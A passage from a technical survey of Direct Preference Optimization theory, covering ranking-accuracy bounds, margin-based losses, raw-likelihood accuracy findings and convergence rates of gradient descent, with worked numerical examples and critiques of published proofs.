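To prove it, take a single pair with preference probability p, and let q = σ(u) be the model's predicted probability, where u is its score difference. If p and q lie on the same side of 1/2, the model ranks the pair as the majority does and loses no accuracy. If they lie on opposite sides, it loses |2p − 1|, which is twice the distance from p to 1/2. Since 1/2 lies between p and q, this loss is at most 2|p − q|. A tie (q = 1/2) loses half as much, so the same bound holds.

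The excess logistic risk on the pair is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the KL divergence between two biased coins. Pinsker's inequality bounds |p − q| by √(KL/2), so the accuracy lost on the pair is at most √(2KL). It remains to average over pairs. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, and the result follows. The argument is a standard one from the theory of surrogate losses, and Wills and colleagues claim only its application to DPO as new.

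On a single pair, the inequality is almost exact. If 90% of annotators prefer one response and the model leans very slightly the other way, the model loses 0.80 in accuracy and the bound is 0.86. Averaging over pairs makes the bound much looser. If the model makes this mistake on 1% of pairs and predicts all others perfectly, it loses 0.008 in accuracy, but its excess risk of 0.0037 gives a bound of 0.086.

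The square root arises because a model can misrank near-ties with almost no increase in logistic loss. If every majority were at least 60 to 40, the same argument would limit the accuracy gap to ten times the excess risk, which is a tighter bound than the square root when the excess risk is below 0.02.

### Theorem 12, term by term

The calibration inequality does not involve the sample size. For that, Wills and colleagues bound the excess risk of a network that minimises the empirical logistic risk on n pairs. The network alternates linear maps with the function max(0, t), and its scores are clipped to lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned score ŝ satisfies

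R(ŝ) − R⋆ ≤ C·W^(−4a/d) + I/24 + 8 Rad_n + 2M √( log(2/δ)/(2n) ), with M = log(1 + e^(2B)).

The first term is the approximation error of the network. W is roughly the network's depth times its width, and d is the number of coordinates that describe a prompt and response. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures the smoothness of the ideal score, which must lie between −B and B. C does not depend on W or n. Even in the smoothest case, a = 1, the term shrinks very slowly as W grows if d is large. With d = 100, halving the term requires a W about 34 million times as large.

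The triangle-curl I measures how far the preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Neither more data nor a larger network reduces it.

Rad_n is the Rademacher complexity of the class of clipped scores, which measures how well the class can fit noise. Draw n prompts and responses, and give each one an independent random sign ε_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then look for the score in the class that agrees best with the signs:

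Rad_n = E[ max over s of (1/n) Σ ε_i s(x_i, y_i) ].

Random signs contain no pattern to learn, so any agreement with them comes from the flexibility of the class. The complexity is zero for a class with only one function, because its agreement with the signs averages out, and reaches its maximum of B for a class that can assign any combination of +B and −B to the sampled responses. For linear scores with weights and features of length at most 1, the weights that agree most with the signs point along the average of the signed features. The signed features mostly cancel in that average, so the complexity is at most 1/√n.

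An imaginary second sample of n pairs connects Rademacher complexity with learning. On average, the largest gap between R_n and R over the class is no bigger than the largest difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping a pair with its counterpart in the other sample flips the sign of one term in this difference but leaves the distribution of the largest difference unchanged, so the signs can be chosen at random. This argument, called symmetrisation, bounds the expected largest gap by twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

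The logistic loss never changes faster than the score difference, so applying it does not increase the complexity. Subtracting one score from another at most doubles the complexity. The expected gap is therefore at most 4 Rad_n. The gap enters twice, as in the general bound on excess risk, which gives the factor 8.

The last term covers the chance that the sample is unusually misleading. M is the largest loss that a clipped score can incur, so replacing one pair changes the largest gap by at most M/n. McDiarmid's inequality then limits how far this gap can rise above its expected value. This allowance also enters the bound twice.

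### What the theorem is worth in numbers

Take B = 1, n = 60,000 and 95% confidence. Then M is 2.13, and the last term is

2 × 2.13 × √(3.69/120,000) ≈ 0.024.

With an excess risk of 0.024, the calibration inequality bounds the accuracy gap by √0.048, or about 0.22. If the best achievable accuracy were 75%, the theorem would guarantee only about 53%. Model complexity, approximation error and any departure from Bradley–Terry could weaken this guarantee further.

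Even B = 1 is a favourable choice, since it limits predicted preference probabilities to 88%. With B = 5, the confidence term alone permits a gap of 0.47, while even a coin flip never falls more than 0.5 short of the best accuracy. The dependence on B is still much milder than in the linear theory, whose constant grew exponentially with the score range. It is milder because bounding excess risk does not require converting probabilities back into rewards.

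Adding the complexity term loosens the bound further. For the linear class above, 8 Rad_n is at most 0.033, and the permitted gap rises to 0.34. For a network, the whole bound can improve on a coin flip only if Rad_n is below about 0.013, but a network flexible enough to fit arbitrary signs on 60,000 responses has a Rad_n close to 1.

The rate is also slow. The confidence term shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the accuracy gap it permits shrinks like n^(−1/4), and halving the gap takes sixteen times as many pairs. Bringing this part of the gap down to 0.05 would take about 21 million pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on only 2,000 held-out pairs measures a trained model's accuracy to within 0.03 at the same confidence, whatever the network. Such a test is far more informative than Theorem 12 for judging a particular model, though it does not reveal A⋆.

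The theorem also assumes clipped scores, which ordinary DPO does not use, and an exact minimiser of the empirical risk.

### Why closeness to the best model in the class is not enough

R⋆ may be far below any value the chosen network can reach. A developer might therefore prefer a guarantee that if the loss is close to the lowest in the network's class, the ranking error is also close to the lowest in that class. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove that the common surrogate losses give no useful guarantee of this kind for classes they call equicontinuous.

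The theorem uses a weaker definition of equicontinuity than the usual one. For every ε > 0, there must be a prompt and two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. The theorem also requires that, for any given pair, the class contains a model for each of the two possible rankings, and that it contains the model that scores everything zero.

One pair is enough for the proof. Suppose the network represents the answers "41" and "42" to an arithmetic question almost identically, so no model in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01. Annotators always prefer "42", and the data distribution contains no other pair. The table gives the logistic loss of three models, assuming the class includes models that reach the 0.01 gap in each direction.

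| Lead of the preferred answer | Logistic loss | Loss above the best in the class | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 1 |

Mohri and Zhong use the middle row, where a tie counts as a vote for the first answer, which here is the wrong one. The bottom row shows that the result does not depend on this convention. Replacing 0.01 with ever smaller numbers brings the losses arbitrarily close together, while the ranking errors stay at 0 and 1. Any bound on excess ranking error in terms of excess loss within the class must therefore allow an error of 1, the largest possible value, even when the excess loss is almost zero.

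This does not contradict the calibration inequality, which measures excess risk against all functions. An unrestricted function could bring the loss down to zero by giving "42" an enormous lead, so R⋆ = 0. The model that ties the two answers has an excess risk of 0.693, for which the inequality allows an accuracy gap of up to 1.18. Even the model that ranks the pair correctly has an excess risk of 0.688. In the decomposition of Wills and colleagues, nearly all of this excess risk is approximation error. Excess risk against all functions equals excess risk against the best model in the class if the class contains the minimiser over all functions, as it does when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true reward is in the class. The calibration inequality then also gives a guarantee relative to the class.

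It is less clear how far the negative result applies to language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that networks are continuous and so give similar inputs similar scores. But equicontinuity requires a single limit, shared by all models in the class, on how much scores can differ between similar inputs. No such limit exists if the weights can grow freely, because doubling a reward model's last-layer weights doubles every score difference. The condition holds for networks with a fixed cap on how fast the score can change with the input, a case that *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) had already covered for general pairwise ranking.

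Only finitely many texts exist up to a given length, so if some model can rank each pair correctly, there is a smallest separation that the class can reach on every pair. This gives a guarantee, but it may be very weak when that separation is tiny. Mohri and Zhong also prove a positive result for a finite set of possible pairs whose labels are certain. If some model ranks them all correctly and its scores can grow without limit, the loss can approach zero, and a loss close enough to zero rules out any ranking error.

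A restricted class can fail even when no responses are nearly identical. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, which can raise B's probability only by lowering A's. If 50 of 60 comparisons are between B and C, DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, so the best response is the least likely. The average reward is 0.895, below the 1.0 of a uniform policy. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives A a probability of 0.48, and the average reward is 1.17.

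In the unbalanced case, DPO ranks the most frequently compared pair correctly and misranks the other two. Its accuracy on the data distribution is the highest this class can achieve, and the harm appears only in the policy.

### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose adding a margin γ, an extra lead that the preferred response must have before its loss becomes small. Suppose first that every model in the class separated every pair by at least γ. In a misranked pair, the preferred response would then trail by at least γ, so the loss would be clearly higher than it could have been. For the logistic loss, a model whose loss exceeded the best in the class by e would have an excess ranking error of at most e/γ, apart from correction terms for what the class cannot represent.

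A continuous network on a connected range of inputs cannot satisfy this condition unless it ranks responses the same way for every prompt. If changing the prompt reverses the model's ranking of two responses, their score difference must be zero at some input in between.

Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss by replacing f(u) with f(u − γ). Whenever the score difference u is zero or negative, f(u − γ) is at least f(−γ), so the ranking error is at most the average shifted loss divided by f(−γ). With γ = 0 and the logistic loss, this is the crude bound from the start of the section.

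Their Theorem 6.2 adds an approximation gap to turn this into a guarantee relative to the class. Ignoring the averaging over pairs, this gap is the lowest shifted loss in the class divided by f(−γ), minus the lowest ranking error in the class. In the example with "41" and "42", a margin of 1 gives an approximation gap of 0.994. The theorem still permits a ranking error of 1, so the margin does not make the guarantee useful in the case that motivated it.

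The approximation gap is smaller when the class can produce large score differences, and it also depends on the loss. If score differences cannot exceed 1 and the margin γ is 2, the lowest shifted loss is 62% of f(−γ) for the logistic loss, 44% for the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)², and 30% for the cubic version. These differences are the basis for Mohri and Zhong's claim that losses with steeper tails give better guarantees for models of limited capacity.

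A fixed margin has another drawback, since it demands a clear preference even between paraphrases. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin proportional to a distance D between the two responses:

−log σ( βh − τ D(y_w, y_l) ).

In the main experiments, D was one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning produced by a separate network. The constant τ sets the size of the margin. The accompanying theorem covers a weighted loss that divides each pair's term by the value of f at minus that pair's margin, but the SA-DPO objective omits this weighting.

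Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, which uses the average log-probability per token, a fixed margin and no reference policy. They trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a data set with AI-generated ratings, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k. They split the test pairs into distinct and ambiguous ones at the median distance between the two responses. The figures are ranking accuracies averaged over five runs.

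| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains over SimPO are between 1 and 1.3 percentage points, except on the most ambiguous UltraFeedback pairs. Mohri and Zhong also generated answers to 200 prompts with the Qwen models and judged them with PairRM, a small model that compares responses. SA-DPO won 58.5% of the comparisons with DPO. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%, so the advantage is probably real but may be small. They don't report a comparison of SA-DPO's generated answers with SimPO's.

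A test on 100 nearly identical pairs is harder to interpret. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to SA-DPO relaxing the margin for similar responses. But DPO has no added margin to relax, and the two objectives are nearly the same on similar responses. SA-DPO also ended with a larger score difference, about 6.3 against 1.7, which does not look like the effect of a relaxed margin.

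### Raw likelihood and accuracy relative to the reference

A policy can have perfect contextual preference accuracy and still be no more likely to write the preferred response than its rival. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) counted a pair as correctly ranked if π(y_w|x) was at least π(y_l|x), with no reference policy in the comparison. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined scored below 60% on common data sets. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B each ranked 42% of pairs correctly, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT each ranked 40%. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response raised the figures to 53% or 54%.

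Part of the explanation is that DPO does not aim at raw likelihood. If training succeeded perfectly, the odds between the two responses would be

π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

With β = 0.1 and a 70% majority, the last factor is about 4,800. Even a factor this large can be too small when the preferred response is longer, because longer texts are usually less probable. If the preferred response has 50 extra tokens, each with probability one half, the reference odds against it are about 10^15 to 1. A perfectly trained policy would still rank this pair wrongly by raw likelihood, even though its accuracy relative to the reference would be 100%.

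A perfectly trained model would still have done much better than the tested models. Chen and colleagues computed the raw accuracy that the formula implies over a range of β values, and the medians for the four models were between 93% and 99%. They also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. When its validation loss was lowest, Pythia had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Training mostly increased the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

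Their Theorem 4.1 shows why the loss can fall without such corrections. Let c be the log of the reference model's odds in favour of the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly by raw likelihood exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most log(1 + e^(−βc)). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.47 for c = 5, 0.13 for c = 20 and 0.007 for c = 50. The loss starts at 0.693, so when c = 50 it can fall by 99% without changing which response is more likely.

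Chen and colleagues consider raw likelihood the more practical measure because users sample from π, not from a ratio. But raw likelihood depends heavily on length, and it tracked the quality of generated text only early in a DPO run. Raw ranking accuracy and the win rate, judged by GPT-4 on 500 responses, rose together at first. As the policy moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still declining.

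Later work found higher raw accuracies on some data. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO and measured accuracies of 65% to 82% on UltraFeedback test pairs from the training distribution. The same models scored about 90% on the easy pairs of RM-Bench, where the better response also has the more attractive style, but only 13% to 19% on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse response. Random guessing would score 50%, so the models systematically favoured style on the hard pairs.

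Researchers disagree on how to use these findings. Deng and colleagues enlarge the margin for pairs with a below-average lead, to correct wrong rankings more strongly. *FocalPO* (2025) instead gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Deng and colleagues did not include FocalPO among their baselines.

Scoring responses relative to the reference also has limits. The DPO score of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, while the best listed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 70.0%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the DPO score.

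Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, isolated the effect of scorer type by training DPO scorers and separate reward models from the same language models with the same data and loss. In one experiment, four models learned to prefer agreement over disagreement with a statement. Both kinds of scorer ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still right 100% of the time, but the DPO scores were right only about 2% of the time. In tests on UltraFeedback, separate reward models were usually better on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated ones, while DPO scores did as well or better on mathematics and code.

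Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how a gradient step on one response affects others. A gradient step on a separate reward model raises the score of any response whose internal representation resembles the winner's. A DPO update raises the probability of the winner's particular tokens, and since probabilities sum to one, it can take probability away from their synonyms. In an extreme case, where responses are one token long and training changes only the output layer, they prove that DPO reaches perfect accuracy on the training pairs but stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens absent from training. The calibration inequality still holds, but low risk on the training distribution does not imply low risk on new wordings.

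High ranking accuracy does not imply that a model can write good responses either. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every node of a graph once and return to the start, from other orderings of the nodes. Its DPO score ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, yet the model did not generate a single correct cycle. At β = 0.1, a score lead of 1 corresponds to a 22,000-fold rise in the odds of the correct response relative to the incorrect one, but even that makes little difference if the reference probability of the correct response was 10^(−20). *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the DPO loss falls because a good response gains probability relative to a slightly inferior one, while most of the probability moves to a third response that annotators like far less than either.

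## Gradient descent on the DPO loss

The theorems on DPO's ranking accuracy assume that training finds the exact minimum of the empirical risk. Developers stop long before that, after a few hundred or a few thousand gradient steps, so the resulting policy depends on the optimiser and the length of the run as well as on the loss.

### A typical training run

Each step of gradient descent moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and the learning rate scales that distance. Computing the exact direction requires a pass over all n pairs, so developers estimate it from a small batch. One pass through the whole data set in batches is called an epoch.

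Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, β = 0.1 and RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The learning rate rose from zero to 10^(−6) over the first 150 steps. One epoch over 60,000 pairs takes 938 steps at this batch size.

The Allen Institute for AI followed a similar recipe in 2024 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model. It used the AdamW optimiser, batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate that peaked at 5 × 10^(−7) and then declined linearly. Training stopped after one pass over about 270,000 pairs, or roughly 2,100 steps, whether or not the loss had levelled off. Its β of 5 is not comparable with the usual 0.1, because this version of DPO divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. For a 500-token response, the log-ratio is therefore multiplied by 5/500 = 0.01.

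### The gradient of one pair

For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the DPO loss is −log σ(βh), and its gradient with respect to the network's weights is

−β σ(−βh) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ].

The bracketed term is the direction that widens the gap between the two log-probabilities fastest. The reference policy affects only h, because its probabilities never change.

The factor σ(−βh) is the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite label. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and reference are the same. It rises to 0.88 at βh = −2, where the model ranks the pair wrongly, and falls to 0.12 at βh = 2 and 0.007 at βh = 5. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore dominate each update, while pairs that it already separates well contribute almost nothing.

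This fading makes large leads slow to build. If a single pair's lead βh grows at a speed equal to the weight σ(−βh), going from 0 to 2 takes 8.4 units of time, going from 2 to 4 takes 49, and going from 4 to 6 takes 351.

Other losses weight pairs differently. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes MPO, which directly maximises the probability of the preferred response within the pair. Its gradient contains the product of the two responses' probabilities, which is small whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong. If the rejected response has a 99% probability within the pair, the MPO weight is about 0.01, while a DPO model equally sure of the wrong answer would have a weight of 0.99. The paper reports that DPO converged faster and attributes the difference to this weighting.

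### Convex in the scores, not in the weights

The logistic loss is convex in the score difference. For a single prompt with K possible responses, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) rewrites the policy in terms of K scores that sum to zero and shows that the DPO loss is strictly convex in them, with a unique minimiser. This requires that the comparisons link all the responses and that no compared pair has a unanimous preference. The minimiser generally has no closed form, but the gradient is zero there, so each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

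The loss is convex in the scores, but it need not be convex in a network's weights. Suppose the score difference is the product of two weights, a and b, as in the smallest two-layer network. The loss log(1 + e^(−ab)) is 0.31 at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, but 0.69 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at the midpoint is also zero, so gradient descent started there would never move.

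The loss is convex, however, for log-linear policies, which give each response a probability proportional to exp(θᵀψ(x,y)), with known features ψ. Both responses to a prompt have the same normalising constant, so it cancels in h, which is then linear in θ. A network with all but its last layer frozen is log-linear in this sense if responses are one token long. The argument fails for longer responses because, from the second token onwards, the winner and the loser follow different preceding text, so their normalising constants differ and do not cancel in h.

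### A convergence rate for log-linear policies

Nika and colleagues analyse full-batch gradient descent for log-linear policies. They assume that ψ has length at most 1, that θ has length at most B, and that the two responses in every pair have different features. If a step makes θ longer than B, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted value. The bound on θ ensures that a minimiser exists. Without it, there can be no minimiser when the labels are unanimous.

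Their proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Write ℓ for the empirical DPO loss and ℓ* for its minimum. The condition requires a constant C > 0 such that

½ ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖² ≥ C ( ℓ(θ) − ℓ* ).

This condition means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Unlike strict convexity, it permits flat directions, along which θ changes without affecting the loss. If the curvature also never exceeds L, a step with learning rate 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2L), which is at least C/L times the remaining gap ℓ − ℓ*. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − C/L, so the gap shrinks exponentially. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the gap falls along a straight line.

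From this, Nika and colleagues derive their Theorem 5.3. With a learning rate of order 1/β², the squared distance between θ after t steps and the minimiser, in the data-weighted norm, is at most of order

(1/β) (1 − β/n)^t.

At n = 60,000 and β = 0.1, reducing this bound by a factor of e, about 2.7, takes n/β = 600,000 steps. Each step uses the entire data set, so this amounts to 600,000 epochs. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe takes 938 steps per epoch. Even if each counted as a full-batch step, one epoch would lower the bound by only 0.16%.

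We can learn little about real training from this figure, and the proof behind it has a gap. To establish the PL condition, Nika and colleagues replace the squared length of the average gradient with a sum of the squared lengths of the individual pairs' gradients. This sum is not a valid lower bound, because gradients from different pairs can cancel. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the two gradients are opposite when the model gives each preference probability 1/2. They add up to zero, but the proof's lower bound is positive. The dependence on β is also unclear. The constants in the appendix give a factor of 1 − c/(βn) per step instead of 1 − β/n, and restoring a power of β dropped between two lines of the proof gives 1 − c/n.

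Gradient descent does converge exponentially in this setting, but a standard argument expresses the rate differently. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) applies that argument to DPO. If the curvature lies between μ and L in every direction, a step with learning rate η ≤ 1/L multiplies the distance to the minimiser by at most 1 − ημ. For log-linear DPO, the curvature is β² times the data matrix of feature differences, with each pair weighted by σ(βh)σ(−βh). With η = 1/L, the rate depends on the ratio μ/L, in which the factor β² cancels, and n enters only through the data matrix. When score differences are small, shrinking the error by a factor of e takes about as many steps as the condition number of that matrix (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest positive one). A condition number of 1,000 therefore gives about 1,000 steps, whether there are 6,000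 pairs or 60,000. If score differences can reach 5, convergence is about 38 times slower in the worst case.

Nika and colleagues give a companion result for the second phase of RLHF, which optimises the policy against a fitted reward. The stated error is of order e^(−t)/β, but the full version multiplies t in the exponent by a constant, which is about 2 × 10^(−32) for two responses per prompt, B = 1 and β = 0.1. So although the stated rate looks much faster than DPO's, these theorems don't show which method trains faster.

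### Prompt embeddings and the comparison graph

*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, studies what determines the condition number under a parameterisation closer to a language model's real output layer. The network maps the prompt to an embedding vector and holds an unembedding vector for each response. The inner product of the two vectors determines the response's probability. The analysis covers finite samples of preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards.

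The paper proves linear convergence at a rate that depends on the condition number of the matrix of prompt embeddings, the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, and the graph's maximum degree. Algebraic connectivity is the Laplacian eigenvalue that controlled the Euclidean error of maximum likelihood. The maximum degree is the largest number of comparisons involving any one response.

A simple case shows where the three quantities come from. Suppose the data contain the same set of comparisons for every prompt, and all scores are still nearly equal. The curvature in a given direction is then the product of one factor from the prompt embeddings and one from the Laplacian, so the two condition numbers multiply. The largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is at most twice the maximum degree, and the smallest relevant one is the algebraic connectivity.

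With 100 responses, the graph's contribution is 1 if the data compare every response with every other, 100 for a star and about 4,050 for a path. The star's statistical error is of the same order as the complete graph's, but gradient descent converges more slowly on the star because the central response takes part in all 99 comparisons. A learning rate low enough to keep the central response's score stable is too low for the other 99 responses. An optimiser that adapts the rate for each weight might reduce this slowdown, but the theorem covers only plain gradient descent.

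### Choosing which pairs to sample

So far the pairs have been fixed. If a developer can request new comparisons during training, the choice of pairs also affects how fast DPO converges. Shi and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO converges linearly when both responses are drawn from a uniform distribution, and quadratically with an online sampler that depends on the current policy. Under quadratic convergence, each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step. Both results assume exact gradients.

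The difference comes from σ′(u), the slope of the logistic function at a score difference u, which is much smaller for lopsided pairs than for even ones. An error in a lopsided pair's score difference therefore barely changes the gradient, and gradient descent with a single learning rate corrects it much more slowly than the same error in an even pair.

To cancel the slope, a sampler can draw each pair in proportion to

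1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u).

The constant part corresponds to uniform sampling. The exponential parts correspond to drawing one response with probability proportional to e^(score) and the other with probability proportional to e^(−score), which pairs apparently good responses with apparently bad ones. With a suitable learning rate, the update removes the first-order error and leaves only a second-order term, as Newton's method does.

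With only two responses there is nothing to sample, but the learning rate can serve the same purpose. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) sets the rate to 1/(β²σ′) and readjusts it at every step. The table shows the error in the estimated score difference when the estimate starts at 0, the true difference is 2 and the gradient is exact. The fixed rate would be ideal for two equally preferred responses.

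| Step | Error with a fixed rate | Error with a rescaled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.0018 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.000001 |

Most of this advantage disappears with real labels, because each label is either 0 or 1, while the exact gradient uses the true probability of 88%. Dividing by the small slope magnifies the noise as well as the signal, so near the solution a rescaled step based on one label has a standard error of 3.1 in the score difference. Averaging 10,000 labels per step reduces this to 0.03, which is still larger than the error in the third row of the table. The quadratic phase would therefore last two or three steps, and the estimate would then fluctuate around the answer. A shrinking learning rate can average out the fluctuations, but the error then falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of labels.

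Noise also reverses which pairs are better to compare. The quadratic sampler favours lopsided pairs to make up for their weak gradients, whereas SE-POPO, the exploration algorithm described earlier, favours evenly matched pairs because their labels carry more information. When labels are scarce, the information in each label matters more than making up for weak gradients.

A faster convergence rate also need not mean faster learning. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) bounds the smallest gradient norm reached within T steps. The bound improves when sampling favours pairs that have a large margin and that the policy already ranks correctly, so the paper recommends such sampling for faster convergence. But DPO's gradient is small on those pairs because the weight σ(−βh) is already small, and this does not show that the policy has learned the other pairs. Pair selection can also change the solution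 that training reaches. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, find that both DPO's set of solutions and its convergence depend on which responses the sampling distribution can produce and how good they are.

### Following the margins during training

Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analyse the model from its first training step instead of analysing the minimiser. Their model has a frozen body and a trainable last layer. They track the reward margin r = βh of every training example to determine when it becomes positive. They measure error as the share of new examples with a margin of zero or less.

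Responses consist of one token. Write g(x) for the frozen network's embedding of a prompt. In the limit of very small steps, and with time measured in units set by the learning rate, the margin of example j grows at the speed

(β²/n) Σ_i σ(−r_i) · S_ij · g(x_i)ᵀg(x_j).

S_ij shows whether two examples share preferences. It is 2 if they have the same winner and the same loser, −2 if the winner and loser are swapped, and 0 if they have no token in common. Each training example influences the others, more strongly if their prompts have similar embeddings, and its influence fades as its own margin grows. The same formula gives the speed for an example outside the training set.

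To solve these equations, Im and Li assume that the data fall into K pairs of clusters, one pair per value. For the value "risk-averse", one cluster contains statements that a cautious person would endorse, and the other contains statements they would reject. The embeddings in the i-th pair scatter around b + c_i and b − c_i. The vector b is the same for all the data and has length between 1/4 and 1/2. The vectors c_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to b and to one another. Each cluster has Q training examples, so n = 2KQ, and all examples in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected tokens.

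The proof follows training only until the largest margin could have reached log 3, about 1.1. Until then, every weight σ(−r) stays between 1/4 and 1/2, so the margins grow at a nearly constant speed. An example's own cluster pushes its margin up, and so does the opposite cluster, because the direction c_i and the preference are both reversed there and the two minus signs cancel. Without noise and shared tokens, each margin would grow at a speed between β²/(2K) and β²/K. Theorem 4.2 allows for these effects with a wider range, from β²/(8K) to 5β²/K. Every training margin therefore lies between 0.027 and 1.1 at time K log 3/(5β²).

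The margin therefore has the correct sign on every training example, even though the loss on some of them may still be 0.68, barely below its initial value of 0.693. The calibration inequality cannot guarantee perfect accuracy at so high a loss, but tracking the margins can, because the assumptions about the clusters are so strong.

For new examples, Theorem 4.3 bounds the error at the same moment by

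2KQ² e^(−Q/45).

Because of the exponential, Q has to grow only in proportion to log K. The table gives the number of examples at which the bound falls to 5%.

| Values (K) | Examples per cluster (Q) | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,110 | 2.2 million |

Each new value needs its own examples, so the total grows slightly faster than K.

These figures leave out the theorem's probability of success, which is at least

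1 − 8KQ^(9/4) exp( −min( c√Q/5, Q^(3/4)/256 ) ),

where c is an unspecified positive constant. For K = 10 and Q = 880, the subtracted term is above 100 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The expression becomes positive only at about 160,000 examples per cluster, or 3.2 million in total, and later still if c is small. For very large K, the term with √Q also forces Q to grow like (log K)², faster than the log K that Im and Li report.

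The clusters are also very tight. The theorem limits the standard deviation of each embedding coordinate to 1/(32√Q) and the number of coordinates to 5Q, so a typical embedding lies within about 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while different centres are at least 1.4 apart. On such data, a rule that copies the answer of the nearest training example would almost always be right after seeing one example per cluster. The theorem requires hundreds or thousands of examples because of its proof technique, so this number does not measure how hard human values are to learn.

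Diversity here means that the values concern different statements, not that labels disagree. Every example in a cluster has the same noiseless label, so the theory describes one model learning many separate topics, although Im and Li treat noisy labels in other work. The theory also allows a token to appear at most four times among the clusters' responses. Answering "yes" or "no" to questions about every value would exceed that limit for all but small K.

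Im and Li checked the geometry on Anthropic's persona data set, which contains statements that people with particular traits or views would or would not make. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings for ten randomly chosen personas had a large common component. After they subtracted it, the average similarity between different personas was close to zero, which matches the model's assumption.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas, once with only the last layer trainable and once with all weights trainable. After the same number of steps, margins on both training and test statements were smaller with more personas. With full fine-tuning, test error was close to linear in the number of personas, with an R² of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.95 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B-Base. These results support the prediction that margins grow more slowly as K rises. They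 are weaker evidence for the logarithmic law, because a model trained too briefly on each persona would show the same pattern. Testing the law would require varying the number of examples per persona and finding the smallest number that suffices.

For longer responses, Im and Li derive how fast each token's reward changes but do not prove a bound. The expression still contains products of embeddings, and it also includes the probabilities the model gives to other tokens. Those probabilities change during training, so the rewards no longer change at the nearly constant speeds that the proof relies on.

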